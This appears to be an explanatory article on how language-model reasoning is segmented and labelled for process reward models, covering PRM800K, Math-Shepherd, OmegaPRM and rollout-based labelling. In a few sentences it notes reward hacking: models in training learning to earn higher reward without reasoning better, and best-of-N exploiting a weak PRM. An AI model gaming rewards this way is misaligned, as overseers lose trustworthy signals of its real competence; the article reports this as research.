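# How reasoning is divided into steps for process supervision

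## What a reasoning step is and why its boundaries matter

Process supervision is a method of training or checking a language model in which people or programs judge the steps of the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Researchers developed it mainly on mathematics problems, where answers are easy to check and one mistake partway through a solution often makes the rest wrong.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given a problem, it usually writes out some working before answering, called its reasoning trace. A reader sees steps in the trace, but the model has only produced a sequence of tokens, and a line break or a "therefore" doesn't necessarily fall where a thought ends. Anyone who wants to judge the steps must first decide where each one starts and ends. The review of methods in *TRACES* (2026), a study of when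 to cut a model's reasoning short, found no consensus on what a reasoning step is.

In practice, a step is whatever stretch of the trace receives one label or one score. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models that reason about images, treats a step as the basic unit to which a reward attaches. This definition is a little circular, because the labelling determines the steps, but it leaves the decision to whoever divides the trace. The rule or model that divides the trace is the segmentation, and the size of the pieces is the granularity, which can range from a single token to the whole solution.

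### Outcome and process supervision

Supervision means the judgements a model learns from. Outcome supervision applies only to the final result, which in mathematics is usually checked against an answer key. Process supervision applies to each step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. To label steps, annotators read a model's solution beside a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Without a separate model to score solutions, the final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for outcome supervision and 22.3% for process supervision.

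Among problems with correct final answers, however, the best system trained only on final answers had a wrong step in 12.4% of its traces, against 3.8% for the best process-based system. These figures are uncertain because annotators disagreed. The first ranges from 2.1% if both annotators had to object to 22.8% if one was enough, and the second from 0.5% to 7.1%. The direction of the difference still makes sense, because outcome supervision fully rewards a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

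### Choosing solutions and rewarding models

A verifier is any model or program that judges a solution or a step. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Verifiers have two main uses, and step boundaries matter for both.

A verifier can be used to choose among several attempts at the same problem. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each test problem, ranked them with a verifier and returned the highest-ranked one, a procedure now known as best-of-N. On their problems, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With their smaller model, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then fell, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

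Best-of-N is also a way to measure the verifier. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept the model that writes the solutions fixed, took the solution each verifier scored highest for every problem, and counted how many had the right answer. To rank whole solutions, a PRM must combine its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct, and this worked better than taking the lowest score. With multiplication, a solution's score depends on how many steps it is divided into. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60 and five give about 0.77, so of two equally sound solutions, the one divided into more steps ranks lower.

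The other use is to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's well-rewarded attempts more likely. In one version that Uesato and colleagues tried, the model wrote 96 candidates for its next step, the PRM picked the best, and the model continued from there. The step boundary then determines how much the model writes before the PRM checks it. According to a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, PRMs often beat ORMs at choosing among solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. PRM scores are noisier, and a model in training can learn to earn higher rewards without reasoning any better.

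What process supervision is supposed to buy in both uses is easier credit assignment, that is, working out which part of a solution made it succeed or fail. One final reward supervises many tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the difficulty. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows it plainly. GRPO samples a group of solutions to one problem, gives solution i a reward rᵢ (say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and computes

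aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

It then uses that single number aᵢ for every token of the solution, good or bad. The signal is even weaker on hard problems. Lightman and colleagues point out that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong adds little information compared with learning where it went wrong.

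### A process reward model as a cut and a score

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, give a definition that makes the role of the boundaries explicit. Let y be the trace, a sequence of tokens. A PRM is a function that turns y into a list of pairs,

f(y) = ((s₁, r₁), (s₂, r₂), …, (sₙ, rₙ)),

where the pieces s₁ to sₙ, laid end to end, give back y, and each r is a number, the reward for its piece. So a PRM consists of two choices: a way of cutting the trace, and a way of scoring each piece. An ORM is the special case with a single piece, f(y) = ((y, r)). At the other end, n equals the number of tokens and every token gets its own score.

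Most descriptions state only the second choice, how to score each step. The survey by Liu and colleagues, for instance, defines the reward for step i as a function of the problem, the earlier steps and step i itself, which takes the steps as given. The survey does list defining a step among the difficulties of training a PRM, since models write in such different styles. The formula shows that a step's score depends on what came before it, but it omits segmentation, and the same scoring network with a different segmentation is a different PRM. When one published PRM outperforms another, the reason may be better segmentation, a better scorer, or both.

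Step boundaries can arise without anyone choosing them. Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions about how it is run, GRPO behaves like a PRM even when all its rewards are outcome rewards. Suppose three sampled solutions open with the same tokens and then diverge. Their updates to the shared opening add up to the same total as if the opening had its own reward, equal to the average of the three solutions' rewards. A boundary therefore falls wherever sampled solutions diverge. If no two solutions share an opening, the implicit PRM reduces to an ORM.

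### One wrong solution and four ways to cut it

PRM800K is a dataset from Lightman and colleagues in which people labelled model solutions line by line. In one printed sample record, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The right answer is 40,000. The model wrote 16 lines and answered 320,000, which can't be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger.

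The first line restates the task and the second proposes to factor both numbers into primes. The third line reads, in mathematical notation,

200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴.

The first equality is false, because 2⁵·10⁴ is 320,000. The second is true, because 2⁵·10⁴ does equal 2⁹·5⁴. (The correct factorisation of 200,000 is 2⁶·5⁵.) Lines 4 to 13 correctly work out the prime factors of 20!. Line 14 correctly says to take the lowest power of each shared prime. Line 15 applies this rule to the wrong factorisation and gets 2⁹ and 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ and 5⁴, and line 16 multiplies these out to 320,000. Thirteen of the 16 lines are correct, and the errors in the other three all come from the first equality in line 3.

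Where the first error is depends on the cut:

| Cut | Number of pieces | First wrong piece | What shares its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| By single equality | 6 equalities | Equality 1 | Nothing else |
| By line | 16 | Step 3 | The true equality in line 3 |
| In blocks of three lines | 6, the last with one line | Block 1 | Lines 1 and 2 and the true equality |
| Not at all | 1 | The whole solution | All 13 sound lines |

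A judge that checks only equalities, the finest division in the table, narrows the mistake to a few symbols but skips everything the model wrote in words, including the wrong powers in line 15. It also accepts line 16, because 2⁹·5⁴ = 512·625 = 320,000 is correct arithmetic. That line is wrong only as a statement about the greatest common factor of the two numbers.

So one also has to define what a label means. Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether all the steps so far are correct, so every line from the third onward, including the faultless factorisation of 20!, would be "incorrect". Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by supervising only up to the first wrong step. In this record, the labeller rated the first two lines neutral and the third negative, and the labels end there. OpenAI's PRM at the time scored the whole solution at about 0.011, where 1 would mean certainty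 that every step is correct.

In training, the boundary also determines which tokens a penalty affects. Yoon and colleagues' method applies a step's training signal to all the tokens in that step. A penalty for line 3 would therefore discourage the true equality along with the false one, a penalty for the first block would also discourage two sensible opening lines, and a penalty for the whole solution treated as one step would discourage everything.

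### Ways of cutting, and how to compare them

Researchers divide reasoning traces into steps in roughly six ways. The most common unit is the line or sentence. *PACR* (2025), for example, starts a new step at a line break or at a full stop followed by a space. Others use a fixed length, as in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), where a step is a set number of tokens extended to the next line break. Cobbe and colleagues scored every token. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cuts where the model had low confidence, meaning it gave a low probability to the token it wrote. In *StepWiser* (2025), the model proposes the steps after training on examples of reasoning divided into coherent chunks. Steps can also be logical units, such as an equation in *MathEDU* (2025), which is about marking students' work, or an operation that a program can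 check without a learned judge, as in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

Splitting reasoning at line breaks is popular partly because some models are trained to write one step per line. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their model to do this solely to make the steps easy to separate. Splitting at line breaks is less reliable for a model without that training.

Three quantities help compare ways of dividing a solution into steps. One is label cost, the number of labels times the price of each. The price depends on whether the labeller is a person, a formal proof checker, or a program that samples continuations of a partial solution and checks whether they reach the right answer. Labelling only every k-th step, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) formalizes, also reduces the cost. With k = 1, this is close to full process supervision, and when k equals the length of the solution,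 only the outcome is labelled. On the 20! solution, k = 2 would label every even-numbered line, and if each label covered only its own line, none would cover the mistake.

Coarser labels do not always take less work to produce. With an answer key, a program can mark the 20! solution wrong with almost no work. Without one, a person has to read as far as line 3 to know that it is wrong, and by then has found the first error. Lightman and colleagues make the general point that when the final answer cannot be checked easily, judging a whole solution takes the same work as finding its first mistake.

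The second quantity is how precisely the labels or scores locate an error. For the 20! solution, this ranges from a few symbols to all 16 lines. Researchers test it directly with first-error location, the task of identifying the earliest wrong step or saying that there is none.

Verifier accuracy is the third, and best-of-N is the usual measure of it. Best-of-N grades only the final answer, so a verifier gets the same credit for picking a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A verifier can also do well at best-of-N without being able to find errors at all. Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier much smaller than the model it was judging still worked remarkably well, and they suspected that it often relied on fairly coarse cues rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

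## PRM800K, where each line is a step and people label it

OpenAI released PRM800K, which contains the 20! solution, in 2023 alongside *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Its problems come from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Many later papers on PRMs train on its labels, borrow its definitions or propose alternatives to it, so its idea of a step has stayed in use longer than the model that wrote the solutions.

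### Building the boundary into the text

The generator, the model that writes the solutions, began as the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token. Lightman and colleagues prompted it with a few examples to solve MATH training problems one step per line, discarded the solutions with wrong answers, and fine-tuned it on the rest in a single pass. The fine-tuned model put each step on its own line, so a program could separate the steps at the line breaks and nobody had to decide where each one ended.

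Putting each step on its own line also made the PRM simple to build. The model predicts a label after the last token of each line, so it can score every step of a solution in one pass.

The prompt examples and GPT-4's own tendencies together determined how much went on each line, and the lines came out short. For example, one problem in the labelling interface is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model wrote "So 5x = 2(3x-7)" on one line and "So 5x = 6x - 14" on the next. A labeller who rejects a line this short is rejecting a single algebraic move.

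### Three labels, and lines too small for them

Labellers rated each line positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative.

Under this definition, a true statement can be labelled negative. The instructions gave labellers roughly 30 seconds to verify a line and told them to mark it bad if they would need pencil and paper. A correct line that condenses a page of algebra is therefore labelled negative, so the labels in effect limit how much reasoning a step can contain.

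They are less successful at the lower end. The first two lines of the 20! solution restate the task and propose a plan. Both got 0, for neutral, because neither is wrong and neither makes progress. The second rating is debatable, since the rest of the solution follows the plan and the instructions let a labeller give credit to a line that sets a direction. Whether the plan counts as progress depends on how the model uses it in later lines.

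Whether a line ends before or after a calculation can change its label. At the third line of this record, where the first error is, the labeller also rated four alternative lines. One of them, "I can use a factor tree to find the prime factors of 200,000", got 0. Another, which opens with the same words but continues into the false factorisation, got −1.

Labels can also depend on earlier lines. The instructions discuss a solution that looks for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ by listing 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on, one power per line. The labeller should mark the early lines positive, then switch to neutral somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰. The later lines are just as correct, but by then the solution is delaying the observation that the last digits repeat.

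Omissions are even harder to assign to a step. Suppose a model solves x² + x = 0 by factoring it as x(x + 1) = 0, notes that if x is not 0 then x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. Under the instructions, labelers accept the first two lines and reject the answer, because the model never dealt with x = 0. When a step is missing, they reject the line that makes it too late to fill the gap.

People and models seem to find progress harder to judge than correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that search for documents before answering. It reports an audit of its step labels using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 on answer steps but 0.12 on whether a block of reasoning added useful information. The 0.12 is a rough figure because reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit.

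One fix is to merge short steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which checks solutions step by step with a language model, joins any step of fewer than 12 tokens to the next one so that each has enough content to evaluate. This wouldn't help with the 20! solution, because both neutral lines are longer than 12 tokens but contain no claim to check.

The neutral label mattered little for choosing solutions. Lightman and colleagues introduced it so that they could decide how to treat ambiguous lines at test time. Counting neutral as positive rather than negative changed the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point, whichever way they combined the step scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, also found little difference between training with two labels and with three.

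### Collecting a million labels

The full release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, OpenAI dropped the quality-control labels and those from tasks that labellers couldn't complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Both sets average about 10.7 labels per solution. This isn't the average number of lines, because labelling usually stopped before the end and some labels went to alternative lines. For example, the 20! solution has 16 lines and received seven ratings.

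PRM800K is about 80 times larger than the dataset of Uesato and colleagues, which had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The labeller of the 20! solution spent 278 seconds on it, or about 40 seconds a rating. This one record may not be typical, but at that pace the whole collection would have taken about 12,000 hours.

Collection ran in two phases, and the procedure changed a great deal between them.

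| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training labels | About 5% | About 95% |
| What the labeller rated | Several candidates for each next line | A finished solution, line by line |
| Where a solution with an error led | On from a sound line | To the end of the task, at the first negative line |
| Solutions ending in the right answer | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps labelled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

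In phase 1 the labeller and the model built each solution together. The solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. If every candidate was negative, the labeller could write a line of their own. This steered most solutions to the right answer, but it was slow. Candidates repeated one another, and solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral lines that were reasonable but made no progress. In a July 2022 record that Birch-san (2023) copied to a public page, the problem is to count the two-digit integers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. Two of the model's candidate lines call the integers x and suggest thinking about remainders, and the labeller rated both 0 (neutral). One-line steps make this more likely, because a model can produce any number of reasonable lines without solving the problem.

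For phase 2, OpenAI generated complete solutions in advance, ranked them with its best PRM so far, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that had wrong answers. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one line in each of these, so the labels would correct it where it was failing. OpenAI repeated the cycle ten times and retrained the PRM each time. Most of the solutions in phase 2 are wrong, but a high share of the labelled steps are correct, largely because labellers stop at the first error and every line they pass before it is correct.

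To qualify, labellers had to match researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a test of 30 solutions. OpenAI then mixed more marked solutions into the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far. The 75% pass mark suggests that even careful people did not find it obvious whether a line was acceptable.

### Why labelling stops at the first error

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for labelling only up to the first mistake. The first is that it simplifies the comparison with outcome supervision. If a solution is right, both kinds of supervision show that every step is correct. If it is wrong, both show that a mistake exists, and process supervision adds only its location. Labels on later lines would have given process supervision a further advantage and made it harder to tell what caused any difference in results. The second reason is that finding the first mistake takes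 about as much work as judging a whole solution without an answer key.

Neither reason implies that labels after the first error would be useless for training. They concern a clean experiment and a fair price.

People can agree on the judgement the rule requires. After removing unreliable annotators, Uesato and colleagues measured 92% agreement (κ = 0.915) on which step was the first wrong one. For solutions that reached the right answer, κ was only 0.34 on whether the reasoning contained any mistake. They explain that a wrong answer usually comes with a fairly clear-cut wrong step, while errors that leave the answer intact are subtler. Phase 2 of PRM800K consists mostly of solutions with wrong answers, so it concentrates on the easier judgement.

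The PRM therefore gets almost no examples of what follows a mistake. At test time it still scores the whole solution, which in the 20! problem includes ten correct lines about the prime factors of 20! that come after the false factorisation.

### What the labels bought

To test the PRM, Lightman and colleagues held out 500 MATH problems and sampled 1,860 solutions to each. The solution that the PRM ranked highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The PRM's lead over the ORM widened as the number of samples grew. The PRM also led on recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 72.9% against the ORM's 63.8% when choosing among 100 solutions.

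This comparison does not clearly favour either verifier, because the two were trained on different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, with 100 ordinary samples per problem. OpenAI selected the PRM's training set to be difficult, and most of the solutions in it were wrong. Grading by the answer key also counts a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

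So they ran a smaller experiment with models that had used roughly 200 times less computing power in pretraining. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and gave the same solutions to three verifiers, changing only the labels:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first line it rejected
- one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every line
- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

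In this experiment, the large PRM replaced human labellers, whom OpenAI could not afford at this scale, and it rejected any line to which it gave more than a 20% chance of being negative. Verifiers trained on its step labels did best at every amount of training data. Its whole-solution labels gave better results than answer checking, as one would expect if answer checking rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, but worse results than its step labels. Because the same model produced both kinds of label, this is the strongest evidence in the paper that training a verifier on where a solution fails helps more than training it only on whether the solution fails.

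In the same setup, training on solutions picked at random needed an estimated 2.6 times as much data as training on convincing wrong solutions.

These experiments compare supervising each line with supervising the whole solution. None varied the size of a step, so they don't show whether three-line blocks would have done nearly as well for less money, or whether single equations would have done better. In the small experiment, the judge had also learned from one-line labels, so the result depends even more on that step size. Anyone can merge the released labels into larger blocks by calling a block wrong if it contains the first negative line. Smaller steps would need new labels, because a line such as the third in the 20! solution has a single −1 for both a false equality and a true one.

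The paper also illustrates error location more through examples than through measurement. Lightman and colleagues print a dozen scored solutions, including four in which the PRM accepted a wrong line. In one, the model counts five ways for Bob to return a ball of the same colour that Alice gave him, one for each colour. Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from each time, so the count should be ten. The line looks plausible on its own, and a reader can spot the mistake only by keeping track of the state of the game.

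### How long the one-line step lasted

Later work kept the short step but changed much of the rest. For its PRM baselines, *AutoPRM* (2024) had people find the first significant error, then labelled every step after it incorrect, as Uesato and colleagues had done, instead of leaving those steps out. *VersaPRM* (2025), which uses synthetic data to extend PRMs beyond mathematics, defines good and merely acceptable steps much as OpenAI did, and also gives "Good job!" as an example of a line that adds nothing. A PRM in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) still gives a label after each short sentence, such as one that adds 35 and 7 to get Alice's age.

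PRM800K's labels have been less useful than its step format for work with other models. Wang and colleagues labelled steps automatically from sampled continuations and reported that the resulting verifier did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to their dataset being four times larger and to the difference between GPT-4's solutions and those of the open models they were testing. Their comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, found PRM800K "largely ineffective" for Google's PaLM 2 models, because even best-of-N was enough to exploit the resulting PRM. They also suspected the mismatch with GPT-4's text. They gave up the labels but used PRM800K solutions as prompt examples to make PaLM 2 write in steps.

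By 2025, PRMs trained on PRM800K served mainly as baselines. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that one with 7 billion parameters found the first error in 53.1% of faulty solutions to grade-school problems and 29.8% of faulty solutions to the hardest competition problems.

PRM800K's way of dividing and labelling steps is poorly suited to reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. PRM800K's generator wrote solutions of about a dozen lines without going back to revise them. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in which it tries an approach, questions it and backtracks, so a single line can be a hesitation or half of an abandoned idea. In phase 2, labelling stops at the first mistake, so if the model corrects that mistake ten lines later, the labeller never reaches the correction.

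## Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, where sampled continuations label the steps

A person spent about 40 seconds on each rating of the 20! solution, and the finished PRM800K labels worked poorly on text from other models. A program that could label any model's solutions on demand would avoid both problems. Math-Shepherd, the dataset and verifier that Wang and colleagues released in December 2023, does this by completing a solution several times from the end of each step and counting how often the completions reach the right answer. This method, usually called Monte Carlo estimation, needs an answer key but doesn't need anyone to read the steps.

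### Finishing the solution from every boundary

To label the 20! solution this way, a program first cuts it at the line breaks. It gives the problem and line 1 to a language model, known as the completer, which writes the rest of the solution J times. Each of these continuations is a rollout. The program checks the J final answers against the key (40,000), then does the same with lines 1 and 2, with lines 1 to 3, and so on down the page. If K of the J rollouts are right, the boundary can get either of two labels:

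hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, otherwise 0

soft label = K / J

Two successes in eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25.

Both labels describe all the text up to the boundary (the prefix), because the completer continues from all of it. Line 3 can be found to be at fault only by comparing prefixes, when some rollouts from lines 1 and 2 succeed and none from lines 1 to 3 do. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A step can have that potential without being true, and most of the later problems come from this difference.

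Luck matters too. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the number of successes as a binomial draw, like counting heads in J tosses of a biased coin. If each rollout succeeds with probability r, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

1 − (1 − r)ᴶ.

With r = 0.1 and J = 8, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 57%. If the completer finishes a sound prefix of a hard problem correctly one time in ten, the prefix gets a 0 in 43% of cases. A faulty prefix that the completer repairs one time in ten gets a 1 in 57% of cases. With J = 32, both get a 1 about 97% of the time, so more rollouts make the label more accurate for the sound prefix and less accurate for the faulty one.

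Every boundary needs its own J rollouts, so the number of boundaries sets the bill. The 20! solution has 16 lines, and the last one contains the answer, which leaves 15 boundaries to label. At eight rollouts each, that is 120 continuations for one solution. Each continuation runs to the end of the problem. If the lines are equally long and the completer writes about as much as the text it replaces, the total comes to

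J × L × (n − 1) / 2

for a solution of length L in n pieces. Here that is 60 times the length of the solution being labelled. Cutting the text twice as finely roughly doubles it.

### Math-Shepherd's data and results

Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and ran eight rollouts from every step with Llemma-7B, an open model for mathematics. This gave about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained the PRM on hard labels, mainly because these fitted a standard training pipeline.

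The gains were consistent and mostly small. When the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 256 solutions per problem, the PRM chose a correct one for 47.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, the PRM reached 93.3% and the ORM 92.6%. In reinforcement learning, rewarding every step raised the MATH accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewarding only the outcome raised it to 31.3%.

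Math-Shepherd also checked its labels against 160 GSM8K steps annotated by hand. With the best completer and four rollouts, 86% of the hard labels were right. Their accuracy fell with more rollouts, which the paper attributes to false positives, as the formula would predict. Soft labels kept improving with more rollouts, but a PRM trained on them did no better than one trained on hard labels.

The 86% probably overstates how well the method works. GSM8K problems are easy, and the completer had trained on the questions it was helping to label. When Wang and colleagues removed those questions from its training data, the labels became markedly worse.

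### Binary search for the first error

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, started from the PRM800K convention that labels after the first error are unnecessary. If only the first error matters, there is no need to visit every boundary. Their method, OmegaPRM, halves the solution repeatedly. On the 20! solution, if the rollouts behave as they should, the search goes like this:

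1. After line 8, all eight rollouts fail, so the first error is in lines 1 to 8.
2. After line 4, all fail, so it is in lines 1 to 4.
3. After line 2, at least one succeeds, so it is in line 3 or 4.
4. After line 3, all fail, so it is line 3.

The search tests four boundaries and uses 32 rollouts instead of 120. In general, the number of rollouts grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces. The saving in text is smaller because, when the error is early, the search tests early boundaries, where the continuations are longest. Under the same assumptions as before, the completer writes about 23 solutions' worth of text instead of 60.

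The search is valid only if the hard labels are a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s. This requires every sound prefix to produce at least one success and every prefix with an error to produce none. Luo and colleagues state this as an assumption of no false positives or negatives. They tried to make it roughly true by running 32 rollouts from each bare question and dropping the questions that the model always or never solved. This filter is loose because it keeps a question that the model solves 31 times out of 32, and on a question that easy the completer has a good chance of recovering from an error in the prefix.

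OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts. The eight continuations from line 2 may include several with wrong answers, and each of those is a new faulty solution that the program can search in turn. The program stores them all in a tree and decides which to search next partly by the score

Q = α^(1 − MC) · β^(length / 500),

where MC is the soft label at the boundary from which the rollout started, length is in tokens, α is 0.5 and β is 0.9. The score is highest for short wrong rollouts from places where most rollouts succeed. OpenAI had a similar idea when it sent labellers the wrong solutions that its PRM rated highly. A second term favours boundaries that the search has rarely visited.

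With the same amount of compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labelled examples, while labelling every boundary produced 200,000. Binary search over 16 pieces reduces the work only about fourfold, so most of the 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. Luo and colleagues trained on a random 1.5 million of these examples and tested the PRM by using it to weight a vote among 64 sampled solutions.

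| Labels used to train the PRM | Gemini Pro, % of 500 MATH problems | Gemma 2 27B, % of 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain vote) | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 |

The paper's main result is that Gemini Pro's accuracy rises from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain comes from sampling 64 solutions and voting, and the verifier adds the last 2.2 points.

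### Cutting without steps

OmegaPRM treats any run of consecutive tokens as a possible step, so its search doesn't need line or sentence breaks. Luo and colleagues noticed that most solutions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd had fewer than 20 steps, so they aimed for 16. They divided the average solution length by 16 and stopped the search once a step was shorter than that. The resulting steps were about as long as those in the two older datasets.

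Rollouts make this possible because a completer can continue from anywhere, even from half an equation, which a person can't sensibly rate. For example, "200,000 = 2⁵·" is a good prefix, since 2⁵·6,250 is 200,000. The line becomes false only when the model writes 10⁴, so a boundary in the middle of the line could separate the correct part from the error.

Luo and colleagues also observed that many of Math-Shepherd's step divisions lacked coherence, and they hypothesised that training a PRM doesn't require cutting solutions at meaningful points. Their results are compatible with this but don't test it, because OmegaPRM differed from the other datasets in its search, amount of data and type of label as well as its cuts, and they trained no PRM on the same solutions cut at sentence ends.

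The type of label may have mattered a good deal. On a small test set, a PRM trained on soft labels judged 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Wang and colleagues had found no such gap, perhaps because their hard labels on easy problems were already fairly clean.

### Spending rollouts unevenly

Both methods used eight rollouts at every boundary they visited, regardless of how clear the result was. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) adjusted the search to the difficulty of the problem. They found in 22,000 wrong solutions that the first error tends to come early in hard problems and late in easy ones, so they moved the start of the binary search a quarter of the solution earlier or later to match. They also began with 16 rollouts from the question alone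 and added more until over ten had succeeded. Together, the changes used 64% less computation than checking the steps in order.

They also replaced the "any success" rule. They divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate from the question alone, and label the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. Both rates weight each rollout by the probability the completer assigned to it. Suppose a completer solves a problem 80% of the time from the question alone and 30% of the time after some step. The "any success" rule would almost certainly label the step correct, but the ratio is 0.375, so they label it wrong. Their PRM, trained on 50,000 steps labelled this way, beat one trained on PRM800K at ranking solutions from two of the three models tested.

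Running rollouts on only some solutions also saves computation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, accept right-answer solutions without checking their steps if the model usually solves the question. They run rollouts only on wrong solutions to such questions. With a completer of 1.5 billion parameters, they report using 6% of the usual computation. However, some accepted solutions will have reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

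*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, which varies the number of rollouts at each boundary. It starts with six, groups them by length and by the completer's confidence, and adds more to the group with the least certain success rate, up to a total of 32. Boundaries with a success rate between 40% and 60% received 20 rollouts on average, while those below 20% or above 80% received about seven. Ma and colleagues contrast this with a fixed 16 rollouts per boundary, which they attribute to Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, among others. Those two methods used eight, so compared with them Adaptive Monte Carlo Search mostly shifts rollouts to uncertain boundaries and does little to reduce the total.

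*Adaptive Monte Carlo Search* allocates rollouts in a way that suits only soft labels. A soft label estimates r, the probability that a continuation from the prefix reaches the correct answer, and is least certain when r is near 0.5. A hard label records only whether any rollout succeeds, so with eight rollouts it is almost never wrong at r = 0.5. Hard labels are doubtful for prefixes with r near 0.1, where *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search* uses the fewest rollouts.

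All three methods reduce the number of rollouts without changing the size of the steps. The other way to reduce it is to place fewer step boundaries, as AdaptiveStep does by dividing the reasoning only where the model's confidence is low.

### What a million labels cost in 2025

Math-Shepherd's models trained on texts of at most 512 tokens, and at that length Wang and colleagues could reasonably say that rollouts cost much less than human labour. Rollouts take far more compute for reasoning models, which write longer solutions. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write long, self-correcting solutions, which averaged about 5,400 tokens on MATH problems. Labelling nearly a million of its steps with eight rollouts each took about 23,040 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about 83 seconds per step on one GPU. The model had learned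 to group related sentences into large steps, so a MATH solution had only about 13. Cutting at every blank line would have produced many more steps to label.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the labels depended on the completer. They labelled every step of 1,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts from the model that had written the solutions and once with rollouts from a similar model built on Llama 3.1. The two sets of hard labels agreed on 79% of steps. That is weak agreement, since two completers that each marked 85% of steps correct at random would agree about 75% of the time. Agreement fell as the number of steps rose. Some of that fall may be due to difficulty, because harder problems tend to have longer solutions.

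One would expect disagreement from labels that measure a completer's chance of reaching the right answer. That chance is arguably the right thing to measure when choosing which partial solution the same model should continue, but it is a much less reliable guide to where a solution went wrong. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues from it. They compared hard labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K and found accuracies from 61% to 67%. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 63%, below a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

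### Finer cuts and repaired mistakes

Smaller steps make this noise worse. Suppose a completer succeeds 30% of the time from any sound prefix of a particular solution. With eight rollouts, there is a 5.8% chance that all of them fail and the sound prefix is labeled 0. If three sound boundaries come before the real error, the chance that at least one is wrongly labeled 0 is 16%. If the same text is divided at twelve boundaries, the chance is 51%, so the first error will be marked too early about half the time.

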